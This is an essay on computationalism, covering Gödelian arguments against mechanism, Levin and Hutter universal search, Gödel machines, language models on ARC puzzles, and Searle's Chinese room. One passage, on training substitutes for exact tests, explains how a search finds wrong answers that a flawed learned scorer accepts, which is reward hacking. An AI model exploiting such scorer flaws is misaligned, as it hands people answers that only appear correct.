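Gödel himself had raised this possibility in a 1951 lecture, where he considered a machine that produces exactly the mathematical statements that people could in principle prove. If people can prove only truths, the machine's system is consistent, so its Gödel sentence is true but the machine can't produce it. People therefore can't prove the sentence either, by any method. They also can't prove its denial, which is false.

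Gödel's disjunction is the conclusion that either no machine matches the human mind in mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, or both. Gödel believed that the first alternative was true and the second false, but he didn't claim to have proved it. He remarked that if our minds were machines, we couldn't fully understand how they work, and would mistake this inability for a sign that our minds have no limits.

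Koellner examines all this in a formal theory of what machines can prove, what an idealised mind can prove, and what is true. The disjunction is a theorem of that theory. The theory also separates three claims about the mind that are easy to confuse:

- The mind is equivalent to some machine. William Reinhardt proved that this is consistent with the theory.
- The mind knows that it is equivalent to some machine. Timothy Carlson proved that this is consistent with the theory as well.
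- There is a particular machine to which the mind knows that it is equivalent. Reinhardt proved that the theory rules this out.

A raffle shows the difference between the last two. Everyone who buys a ticket knows that some ticket will win, but nobody knows which. Lucas concluded from Gödel's theorem that we are not machines, but the theorem shows at most that we can't identify which machine we are. Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that we might be machines without being able to know which.

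The mind in these results knows every truth of elementary logic, including truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner assumes this to give Lucas and Penrose every advantage, and their conclusion still doesn't follow. Even if it did, it would apply to a mind quite unlike a mathematician's.

### Penrose's versions

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose used an argument close to Lucas's, and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he stated its conclusion more carefully:

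1. Suppose that mathematicians find out mathematical truths by following an algorithm that they can know to be sound.
2. They can then know that its Gödel sentence is true.
3. The algorithm, being sound, can't establish that sentence.
4. So mathematicians don't find out mathematical truths by following a "knowably sound" algorithm.

Chalmers accepts this much, and Koellner's theory proves a version of it. To show that mathematicians use no algorithm at all, Penrose also had to rule out a sound algorithm that they can't know to be sound. He argued that such an algorithm could be reduced to axioms and rules, and that mathematicians were unlikely to rely on any they found dubious. Chalmers replies that the algorithm might be something like a simulation of a whole brain. Any such program can be turned into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could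 tell by looking at them whether they were valid.

Penrose (1996) says he only meant to show how far-fetched such an algorithm would be. Natural selection would have had to produce it, although our remote ancestors had no use for the subtle mathematics it would have to get right. He thinks selection favoured a general ability to understand. It probably did, but a general ability can still be computational.

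He also considers robots that engineers build to do mathematics. Even if the finished robots were too complicated for anyone to understand, the engineers would know the procedures that produced them, and he argues that those procedures determine a formal system. But the argument also requires someone to know that the procedures lead only to truths, and today's engineers know exactly how they train a neural network without knowing which of its answers will be right.

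### "I am F"

Penrose's 1994 book also contains a newer argument, which Chalmers thinks most commentators missed. A mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the system F contains every method of proof available to people.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. Add the statement "I am F" to F, and call the result F′. On my supposition the added statement is true, so F′ is sound too.
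4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it.
5. But I have just reached that sentence by reasoning from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is supposed to contain all such reasoning. So F′ can prove it after all, which is a contradiction.
6. So I am not F, whichever system F is.

The mathematician no longer has to inspect F and see that it is sound, which was the weak point of the earlier versions. In Chalmers's summary, the second step requires the mathematician to know that he is F, not just suppose it. If so, the argument shows only that nobody could know which system he is. Penrose insists that supposing it is enough, and concludes that we are not any system we could come to know.

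Chalmers traces the problem to the mathematician's claim to know that his own methods are sound. Following a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he argues that complete certainty of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction without any assumption about F. A reasoner who is certain that she is consistent, and who knows what she believes, can use Gödel's method to construct a sentence H that means "I don't believe H." She can see that believing H would lead her to contradict herself, since she would believe both that she believes it and that she doesn't. She is certain that she is consistent, so she concludes that she doesn't believe H. But that is what H means, so she now believes H and has contradicted herself. The argument doesn't assume that she is a computer, so it would apply equally to an immaterial soul with the same certainty.

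Penrose (1996) replies that the contradiction arises only if the reasoner may assert anything she likes. If she may assert only that particular computations never stop, she cannot assert H, so she can trust all her assertions without contradiction. He is right that limited trust in oneself is coherent. But his own argument seems to need more, because the mathematician must also trust conclusions of the form "If I am F, then this computation never stops", and these are conditional claims, which the restriction does not permit.

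Later work has tried to write out Penrose's new argument in full. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, treats it as the most sophisticated case against mechanism, and finds that it needs a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth, which gives rise to paradoxes such as the liar. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* concludes that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. A modified version works in one reasonable theory, but only by exploiting a pathological feature of that theory.

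Feferman, a logician at Stanford, shares Penrose's conclusion and finds computational models of the mind extremely implausible, which makes his criticism in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* useful. He lists several technical errors in the 1994 book and decides that they don't matter much, since Penrose could correct them without changing his case. But he says that the case does nothing to strengthen his own conviction.

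### Proofs in Lean, and what machines can equal

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right then nobody can build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people. It doesn't follow that machines can't match human mathematicians, because a machine could lack one human ability and still be much better at mathematics. Lucas even allows that someone might make a mind out of valves and relays, so complicated that its behaviour no longer followed from its parts, but he would not call it a machine.

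Penrose (1996) did draw practical conclusions. He expects that sensitive enough questioning will usually expose a computer that lacks genuine understanding, and he doesn't believe a computer-controlled robot could converse as fluently as the fictional one in his book. Language models now converse at least that fluently, so he was wrong about conversation. His prediction about questioning is harder to judge, because a failure to expose the machine might only mean that the questions weren't sensitive enough.

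Mathematics offers a stricter test because a computer can check the results. Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that a 175,187-module proof of the hypothesis compiles without errors and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two of his checks were still running when he posted the results.

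A proof of this kind, whether a person or a program finds it, is a derivation in one fixed formal system. That system has its own Gödel sentence, and if the system is consistent, no proof of the sentence from those three axioms will pass Lean's check. Lucas and Penrose never denied that machines could derive theorems in a fixed system, so a program that finds proofs for Lean doesn't refute them, however hard the theorems are.

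The proof also settles Koellner's example, provided that Lean's system is consistent. A consistent system with basic arithmetic can't prove that every number passes a test if some number fails it, because it could also prove that the number fails. So Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added is consistent. People learned this from an enormous derivation in a stronger system, not by seeing it from outside, as Lucas's third premise suggests. They have to take the stronger system's own consistency on trust.

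Machine-found proofs weaken the practical conclusion that Gödel's theorem keeps the real work of mathematics out of reach of machines. Feferman reports that logicians can carry out the bulk of everyday mathematics in relatively weak formal systems. A machine confined to one fixed system could therefore, in principle, prove most of the theorems mathematicians work on. Gödel's theorem doesn't determine whether the machine could find those proofs in a reasonable time, which depends on how difficult the search is.

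Feferman had a different reason for doubting machines. Mathematicians find proofs by using rules of thumb, insight and inspiration, rather than by listing all possible proofs. A machine could check the finished proof, but he thought it couldn't share in the work of finding it. However, programs can now find some proofs without trying every possibility, so his description of mathematicians no longer shows that machines can't get the same results.

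Mathematicians do, on rare occasions, go beyond a system by accepting a new axiom. A program can also do this. If it is given the axiom that Lean's system is consistent, it can prove that system's Gödel sentence. Lucas would say that the program is now a different machine, while a mathematician who accepts a new axiom is still the same mind, because a conscious being can reflect on itself without needing an extra part. But mathematicians usually accept new axioms after years of experience and argument with colleagues, and that experience comes from outside them. A program that can learn from the same sources is not confined to its original axioms either.

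## Searching through all possible programs, 1964 to 2026

Newell and Simon's programs searched through moves in a game or steps in an equation, and people had decided beforehand which moves and steps were allowed. A more general method is to search through programs. Anything a computer can produce is the output of some program, so a search that covers every program also covers every answer a computer can produce. The view that reasoning is a search for an algorithm can then be stated exactly: given a problem and a test, find a program whose output passes the test. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule for which programs to favour, and in 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin proposed a rule for how long to run them.

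### Giving short programs more weight

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a low complexity, because a very short program can print "01" half a million times. A million digits from coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program can do much better than writing them out in full. There are too few short programs to produce most strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

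A string's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, because a program in one language can start with a translator for another. A more serious limitation is that no algorithm can compute it for every string. This follows from the halting problem, since no general method can tell whether a short program that is still running will eventually print the string and stop.

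Solomonoff's "A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference" used program length to make predictions. His prior (the weights that hypotheses have before any evidence) gives a program of length l bits the weight 2^(−l), which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. Suppose a sequence begins 01010101. A 20-bit program might alternate forever, while a 30-bit program might alternate for eight digits and then print only 1s. Both fit the digits seen so far, but the shorter program has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight, so the prediction that the next digit is 0 gets nearly all the weight.

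The Dreyfus brothers' objection to neural networks was that many generalisations fit any set of examples. Solomonoff's prior keeps all of these generalisations but ranks them. The ranking depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could have "alternate for eight digits, then print 1s" as a single short instruction. The choice of language matters little once there is enough data, but it matters a great deal with three or four examples, which is often all that people need.

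### Levin's universal search

Solomonoff's weights ignore how long a program takes, and some programs never finish. Levin turned the weights into shares of computing time:

1. Give every program of length l bits a share 2^(−l) of the computer's time.
2. Run all the programs in parallel, each within its share.
3. Whenever a program stops and gives an output, test the output.
4. Stop at the first output that passes.

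A real computer can do this in rounds. Schmidhuber describes the usual schedule in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. If a round has a budget of T steps, a program of length l may use at most 2^(−l) × T of them. If no program passes, the budget doubles and the next round begins. The last round takes about half the total time, so the earlier rounds only about double it. No method can recognise every program that runs forever, but the search doesn't need one, because such a program can use only its share of each round.

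The cost is easy to derive. Suppose that some program of length l solves the task in t steps, including the steps needed to test its answer. It gets one step in every 2^l, so by the time it has had its t steps, the whole search has taken about

2^l × t steps.

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, states Levin's result in this form. The factor 2^l depends on the program, not on the size of the problem. If a program exists that finds shortest round trips and proves they are shortest, Levin's search is slower than that program by the same factor for thirty cities as for thirty thousand. Cleverer search methods are also programs, so Levin's search tries them too, and none is faster than it by more than a fixed factor.

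But that factor can be enormous. For a program that runs for 1,000 steps:

| Length of the program | Steps in the whole search | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 10^9 | 1 second |
| 40 bits | about 10^15 | 13 days |
| 60 bits | about 10^21 | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | about 10^33 | 40 million billion years |

A hundred bits encode about a dozen typed characters. Making the computer a million times faster lets the search reach programs only twenty bits longer. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the sun, running as fast as physics allows, might in a minute find a 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. Programs of 300 bits would still be out of its reach.

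So a general problem solver that nobody can beat by more than a fixed factor has existed on paper since 1973. For any task with a computable test, it eventually finds an answer if there is one. The claim that machines could in principle solve whatever people can solve is therefore fairly easy to establish, at least for tasks of this kind. A machine's usefulness depends on how much of the factor 2^l it can avoid.

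### How experience shortens the search

If earlier tasks raise the weight of the right program from 2^(−100) to 2^(−20), the search takes about 10^9 steps instead of 10^33, a speedup of 2^80, or about 10^24. The search is faster because it spends a larger share of its time on the right program, which itself runs no faster than before.

A learner can raise a program's weight by giving short names to pieces of code that have been useful before. Suppose a 100-bit program consists of two 45-bit routines and 10 bits to join them. If both routines appeared in earlier solutions and now have 5-bit names, the program is 20 bits long. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, compare this to mathematicians turning a recurring series of steps into a named theorem. The name saves space and makes people more likely to try the theorem on the next problem.

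The weights of all the programs can't add up to more than 1, so raising some means lowering others. Experience therefore helps only if new tasks resemble old ones. Schmidhuber concedes that most pairs of strings have nothing in common, so for tasks picked at random there would usually be nothing to learn. But he points out that teachers don't pick tasks at random, and that nearly all of computer science deals with a few unusual kinds of problem with regularities to exploit.

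His Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, from 2002, is a version of Levin's search that learns in this way. It stores each program that works and protects it from changes. It spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest one that worked and the other half on new ones, which may copy the stored code or edit copies of it. A program can also change the weights of the instructions that might follow it, which lets the solver improve its search method.

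Schmidhuber tested the solver on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is over a billion for thirty disks, so a search through sequences of moves soon becomes hopeless. But a very short program solves every case. It moves all the disks except the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it, using the same procedure for the smaller stacks.

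With 71 basic instructions, the solver got no further than three disks of the Towers of Hanoi in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then added two instructions and first gave it thirty easier tasks, each to write a row of 1s followed by an equally long row of 2s. It solved these in about a third of a day. Within about three more days, it found a ten-instruction program that solves the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks. The first three instructions raise the weights of instructions that the solver had used for the rows of 1s and 2s, and the other seven carry out the procedure. Schmidhuber estimated that the easier tasks made the search about a thousand times faster.

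This is good evidence that the mechanism works as the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that such a machine can manage without help. Schmidhuber chose the easier tasks, raised the weights of the instructions he expected to be useful, and told the machine how to represent the pegs. He calculates that with only the seven instructions the procedure needs, the search could have solved the ten-disk puzzle in less than an hour without any easier tasks. The solver can't invent helpful practice tasks, and a badly chosen series may take longer than tackling the final task directly. The solver also has to undo whatever each failed program did. This is easy in a simulation, but a physical robot can't undo knocking over a vase.

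### Searching for proofs

Levin's search multiplies the running time of the successful program by a large factor. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to reduce that factor to 5. His algorithm divides the computer's time among three processes:

- One process gets 10 per cent of the time and goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that a particular program solves the problem within a particular time limit, and puts those programs on a list.
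- Another process also gets 10 per cent, and works out what each time limit comes to for the data at hand.
- The last process gets 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest known limit, in bursts that double in length, and switches whenever a program with a lower limit turns up.

The total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time to work out t(x)) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time limit of any program that provably solves the problem, for the data x. The numbers c and d depend on the program but not on x. The algorithm doesn't have to test answers, because a proof guarantees them in advance. It therefore also covers problems such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, where checking the result took about as long as computing it by any method Hutter knew.

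The difficulty is now the size of c, which contains a factor of 2 raised to the length of the proof in bits. A 1,000-bit proof, about as long as a short English sentence, makes Hutter's bound on c more than 10^300 steps. Hutter himself calls the bounds "tremendous". Schmidhuber thought both Levin's method and Hutter's could be seen as academic exercises, because constants larger than 2^500 make no sense in our universe. Hutter's algorithm also skips every program that works but has no proof that it works.

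*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applied the same idea to the searcher itself. A Gödel machine contains axioms that describe its hardware, its starting program, what is known about its environment, and a goal, such as maximizing the expected total of future rewards. While one part of the machine works on its tasks, another part searches for a proof that a particular change to the machine's code would serve the goal better than leaving the code as it is. When it finds a proof, the machine makes the change, which can affect any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs.

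The machine changes its code only after proving that making the change now is better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search, so it doesn't automatically accept the first small improvement it finds. Schmidhuber concludes that every change it makes is the best available, given its axioms and resources.

To keep this guarantee, the machine can't make any change that it can't prove useful. Gödel's theorem applies to its formal system, so some improvements can't be proved from its axioms. Far more will have proofs that are too long to find. Schmidhuber answers that humans can't do much either without a proof that a change is useful. This seems wrong. Engineers often adopt changes because they worked in trials, and so do the AI systems that now help to improve their successors. A Gödel machine's axioms may include probabilities, so it could in principle prove that trial results make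 a change a good bet. But someone would have to write axioms that connect tr
ial results with future performance, and nobody has done that for a system as complicated as a large neural network.

### Language models as a guide to the search

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, including every program and every line of reasoning that someone might write down. Training on human code and mathematics raises the probability of steps that people have found useful. Learning requires this change of weights, and nobody could have made it by hand on this scale.

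François Chollet, a software engineer, designed the ARC puzzles to measure how well a system handles new tasks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. When OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on them in December 2024, Chollet argued in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that earlier language models had stored plenty of useful routines but couldn't combine them into a new program for a new task. GPT-4o scored 5 per cent, although simple enumeration had reached up to 50 per cent years before. He thought o3 searched through possible chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that such models write before they answer, and he described these chains as programs in ordinary language.

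Chollet presented this as speculation, since OpenAI had not said how o3 worked. His evidence included o3's expense. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Chollet on his blog as saying that one puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and cost thousands of dollars, because the model had to explore so many paths. A search would cost that much, but so might a model that just writes at great length without comparing many candidates.

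Achille and Soatto doubt that a chain of thought is a program at all, because the model mixes instructions with their results and selects each step as it goes. In their example, a model has to find the largest solution of x³ + 5x² − 74x + 120 = 0. It recalls a theorem that limits the whole-number solutions to the positive and negative divisors of 120. It tries 1, which gives 52, then −1, which gives 198, then 2, which gives 0. It uses that solution to simplify the equation and finds the other two, 5 and −12. This is plainly a search with a test, and it is short because the theorem cut the candidates from infinitely many to 32. Whether training makes chains like this one more likely seems more important than whether they count as programs.

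*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) argues that a language model can already carry out any computable procedure as it generates text, and that training on natural language makes the useful procedures easier to call up. If so, training changes which tasks a model can do quickly without changing the full set it could eventually do. The first claim is disputed. Achille and Soatto note that researchers have argued both ways about whether current models are universal machines, depending on what tools and memory the models may use.

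In the ARC competitions people build the search explicitly. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the year's defining theme was the refinement loop, in which a system writes a program for one puzzle, gets feedback on it, and improves it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes one that used three companies' models. The models wrote programs, a sealed-off computer tested them, and further models ranked the candidates. The system scored 72.9 per cent on the second and harder set of puzzles, a record for public systems at the time, at a cost of $38.90 a puzzle.

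*ARC Prize 2025* also reports competitive results from very small neural networks that had no earlier training and refined their own numerical settings instead of writing code, so these systems don't show that the program has to be written in code. The results do support the claim that search guided by learning beats search alone. Barbadillo (2025) compared the two directly in *Exploring the combination of search and learn for the ARC25 challenge*. His system learned from its failures during the search by treating a wrong program as the right answer to a different puzzle, one whose solution was whatever the program had produced. With the same number of attempts, it did better than a search that didn't learn, but it still solved none of the private test puzzles in the harder set.

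### Measuring intelligence by the time it saves

Levin's search can eventually solve a task without any knowledge of it. Achille and Soatto, who work on AI agents at Amazon, conclude that when solutions can be tested, learning is useful only because it saves time. They therefore propose judging intelligence by success per unit of time or computation, not by success alone.

Achille and Soatto first have to define time for a system that makes random choices. A lock with a 20-digit binary code has 2^20 possible codes, about a million. One machine tries them all. Another guesses the first ten digits at random and then tries the 1,024 ways to complete them. A successful run of the second machine is about a thousand times shorter, but only one run in 1,024 succeeds, so it is not really faster. Achille and Soatto divide the length of a successful run by its probability, which gives about a million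 for both machines. They also show that repeatedly running a model until it succeeds can be a poor strategy, because a few runs may go on practically forever. It is better to divide the time among several attempts, as Levin's search does.

Their central result is that the speed-up from learning equals 2 to the power of the number of bits that past data provide about the solution. Ten useful bits make the search about a thousand times faster. They also show that if a program of length K could have generated all the tasks, past and future, experience can never speed up the search by more than a factor of 2^K. A very simple world would therefore offer little to learn, and learning helps most where there is an endless supply of facts that recur. They think human writing is like this, because the information that one half of a text provides about the other keeps growing with the length of the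 text.

The general argument is more reliable than their numbers. They estimate that the training data a reasoning model needs grows as the length of the solution raised to the power 1/(1 − β), and they put β at about 0.8 for natural language. That makes the power 5, but their worked example uses 1.25, so their figure of about 100,000 training tokens for a 10,000-token solution doesn't follow from the formula. They admit that the figure is far too low for a model trained from scratch anyway.

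Achille and Soatto also predict that a model with enough computing power could become what they call a savant. If it isn't penalised for taking a long time, it can get a perfect score by brute force without learning anything. Larger models might then score better but have less insight. Achille and Soatto support this with a theoretical argument and a sketched curve, not with measurements of real models. Still, their idea gives a precise meaning to the old suspicion that brute-force chess programs had little insight, and it is a good reason to report costs along with scores, as the ARC results do.

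Under this proposal, a machine that had memorised the answers to every task it would ever meet would save the most time, but few people would call it intelligent. Achille and Soatto can reply that they mean tasks the machine hasn't met before. The proposal then depends on how new the tasks are, which the theory leaves to whoever chooses them.

### Tasks without a test

All of this assumes there is a way to test whether a solution works. A proof checker tests proofs, and running software shows whether it does what it should. But nobody has an exact test for a wise policy, a good novel or a sound diagnosis in an unusual case. Hutter says that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all". Achille and Soatto accept that their theory leaves out most real problems, in which a system has to learn what counts as a solution as well as find one.

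Developers have dealt with this by training a substitute for the test. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI trained o1, the model before o3, using formal checks to score its reasoning in code and mathematics, and scores based on human ratings in other subjects. A substitute extends the method to almost any subject, but it has flaws, and a search finds them. Suppose that a 15-bit program produces wrong answers that the substitute accepts, while a correct program takes 40 bits and runs for the same time. Levin's search will reach the wrong program about 33 million (2^25) times sooner. A more powerful search makes this problem worse, because it reaches wrong programs that a weaker one would have missed.

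In other cases it is possible to score an answer, but not to tell whether a better one exists. Achille and Soatto treat this as a question of when to stop. Suppose each further attempt deducts 1 point and is equally likely to produce an answer worth 10 points or one worth nothing. If the best answer so far is worth 8, another attempt has an even chance of gaining 2 points, so its average gain of 1 point equals the deduction. The search should therefore continue if the best answer is worth less than 8 and stop if it is worth more. The rule works well when the odds are known, but someone still has to learn those odds and decide how to score the answers.

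A defender of the search view can also say that people lack exact tests too. A novelist judges a chapter by a sense of quality acquired from reading and from other people's reactions. If a learned, fallible test is good enough for people, it is hard to see why machines need a perfect one. This fairly answers anyone who thinks the lack of an exact test stops machines from doing what people do. It is a less convincing defence of the claim that reasoning *is* a search for programs that pass a test, because deciding what the test should be also looks like reasoning, and often like the hardest part of it. Turing, for example, had no exact test for his account of what counts as a method. His work can also be called a search, with "fits our intuitions and agrees with the alternatives" as the test, but no computer could have run that test in 1936, and Levin's guarantee applies only when a computer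 can run the test.

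## Whether computation is enough for understanding, 1980 to 2026

Levin's search accepts any program whose output passes the test, whether or not the machine knows what its symbols mean. In 1980 Searle argued that running a program can never give a machine that knowledge. If he is right, computationalism is false as an account of understanding, however well programs perform.

### The Chinese room

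In the 1970s some researchers claimed that their programs already understood simple stories. Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program for stories set in restaurants. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burnt one and storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could also answer such questions, because the programmers had given it general information about restaurants.

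Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing a program's work himself, alone in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in a story and some questions, all in Chinese. He follows the rules to choose which symbols to hand back, identifying each symbol by its shape alone. Even if the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's, he can't tell that the story is about a hamburger, or that it is a story at all.

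Searle's target is what he calls strong AI, the view that running the right program is enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his reasoning like this:

1. If strong AI is true, then some program for Chinese makes any system that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

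Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, gave a more general version. Programs handle symbols by their form, minds have thoughts that are about things, and form alone is never enough to give a symbol meaning. So no program is enough for a mind. Searle still held that machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines that do. He thought it was an open scientific question whether other materials could do the same, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

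### Where the understanding might be

The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

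This answer assumes that a person understands whatever goes on inside him. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, suggests asking the room in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't match Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone whose memories and beliefs differ from Searle's, so his ignorance of Chinese is not evidence either way.

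Searle complained that the systems reply begs the question, because it gives no independent reason to think that anything in the room understands. The complaint is fair against anyone who thinks the reply proves that the room understands. But Searle meant the room to refute strong AI, so he has to rule out understanding anywhere in the system, and having the man memorise the rule book doesn't do that. His argument therefore fails as a proof, though its conclusion might still be true.

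The room is also appealing largely because it looks manageable. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or piece of a word it writes. A man who did one every ten seconds would take over 60,000 years to produce a single piece. This is a good reason to distrust our first impression of what such a system could understand, though it doesn't refute Searle's argument, which is about what is possible in principle.

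### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics accept that the room understands nothing and propose a better machine. Some would put the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle replied that anyone who proposes this already concedes that understanding takes more than handling symbols. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the cameras, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he does not know this.

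Anyone who thinks meaning depends on links with the outside world should concede that a program isn't enough by itself. But they can still hold that a program with the right links is enough. Searle's robot example doesn't refute this, because it relies on the same inference as before, that if the man inside doesn't know something, the whole machine doesn't know it either.

Another proposal is to simulate a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle imagined a man who follows instructions for opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (the junction between two neurons). The right Chinese answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand them. Searle concluded that such a simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce thoughts.

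Searle never explained which properties of neurons give them the power to produce understanding. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised this problem in 1980 by imagining that chips replace a person's brain cells one at a time, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. The person would keep talking as usual but, if Searle is right, would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Searle can accept that, but he cannot say when it would happen.

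He also granted that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would reasonably believe it had a mind until we learned that a program explained its behaviour. It is hard to see why learning this should change that belief. Neuroscientists may one day explain all human behaviour by the firing of neurons, without mentioning meaning, but nobody would conclude that people understand nothing.

### Does a rock run every program?

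To show that form doesn't fix meaning, Searle imagined getting bored in the room and deciding that the Chinese symbols stood for chess moves. An onlooker might treat the same symbols as stock market predictions. In his presidential address, he argued that even whether an object is running a program depends on how someone describes it, and he illustrated this by claiming that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

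Hilary Putnam had given a more detailed argument in 1988. Take a machine with two states, A and B, that alternates between them and so goes through ABABABA in seven minutes. Now take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Call its states during the seven minutes s1 to s7, and group them:

- a means s1, s3, s5 or s7.
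- b means s2, s4 or s6.

The rock then goes through the same sequence of states as the machine, abababa. Labels chosen in the same way would match the rock to any other machine of this kind. So if anything that runs a certain program has a mind, rocks have minds.

Chalmers (1996) replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a match on one occasion isn't enough. The rock implements the machine only if it would go on to a state labelled b whenever it was in a state labelled a. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state with no label.

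He admits that this can be repaired. If an object contains a reliable clock, and a part like a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, then suitable labels make it implement any machine that takes no input. But such machines go through a fixed sequence whatever happens around them, so they are a poor model of a mind. The labels are much harder to find when the machine responds to its surroundings. A turnstile has two states as well:

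| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Coin | Unlocked |
| Locked | Push | Locked |
| Unlocked | Push | Locked |
| Unlocked | Coin | Unlocked |

Suppose the turnstile starts locked and the inputs are coin, push, coin, push. Someone could label the states of a nearby rock with a clock in it so that they match the turnstile's states throughout this sequence. But the sequence uses only two rows of the turnstile's table. The rock doesn't implement the turnstile, because if the first person had pushed without paying, the turnstile would have stayed locked, while the rock would still have gone into its "unlocked" state.

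Even this doesn't exclude every odd case. A device with a dial and a record of its inputs that always prints 0 would count as implementing a machine that works out whether each input is prime and then prints 0 regardless. Chalmers therefore requires the parts of a computation to correspond to separate parts of the object, and those parts must affect one another as the program specifies. A false match is still possible in theory, but one with only three parts would have to grow to about 5 × 10^47 times its original size within 100 steps. He accepts that a better definition would exclude these cases too.

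Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given run of a program. If that run is supposed to produce a conscious experience, why should it matter what the system would have done with different inputs? This question is difficult for people who think consciousness is a matter of computation, a view that Fitz (2025) takes as a starting point in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*. It is much less of a problem for an account of ability. A chess player who wins a game by reciting moves is not good at chess unless she could also have answered other replies. Understanding a story likewise includes being able to answer questions that nobody asked.

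The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini excludes the wall in another way. His 2015 book *Physical Computation* defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to process physical states according to a rule that depends only on differences between those states, not on what they are made of. A wall's molecules have no such function. A stomach has a function, but digestion depends on the particular chemistry of food and acid, so a stomach isn't a computer either. This definition also weakens Searle's objection that if the room understands Chinese, his stomach might understand things too.

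Searle expected that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but he thought computation would still depend on an observer. He considered it a plain fact that hearts pump blood. Piccinini thinks it is much the same kind of fact that brains compute, because a mechanism's function in an animal depends on what it contributes to the animal's life. Their disagreement is then about whether functions are objective. That is a legitimate question in the philosophy of biology, but it gives no special reason to doubt that brains compute.

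Putnam's argument therefore fails, and computationalism is not trivial. But neither Chalmers nor Piccinini has shown that computation is enough for understanding. Chalmers calls his account of implementation the easy half of the problem.

### Performance without understanding

The Chinese room argument can't show that machines will perform worse than people, because Searle begins by supposing that the program answers questions as well as a native Chinese speaker. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance and leaves open whether it understands anything, so a superintelligence could exist even if Searle is right that running a program is never enough for understanding.

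People often say a program "doesn't really understand" when they mean that it will fail on unfamiliar cases. Tests can show whether that is true of a particular program, but Searle's argument doesn't support it, because the room he describes answers unfamiliar questions as well as a native speaker would.

If Searle is right, we might learn little from a successful program about how people understand things. We would also have to be careful about saying that a machine "believes" or "knows" something.

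### A proof that nobody understands

In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with an AI model, which raised a similar issue about human understanding. In December, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to understand a proof, share it and gain insight from it. If so, a derivation that nobody can follow is not a full mathematical achievement.

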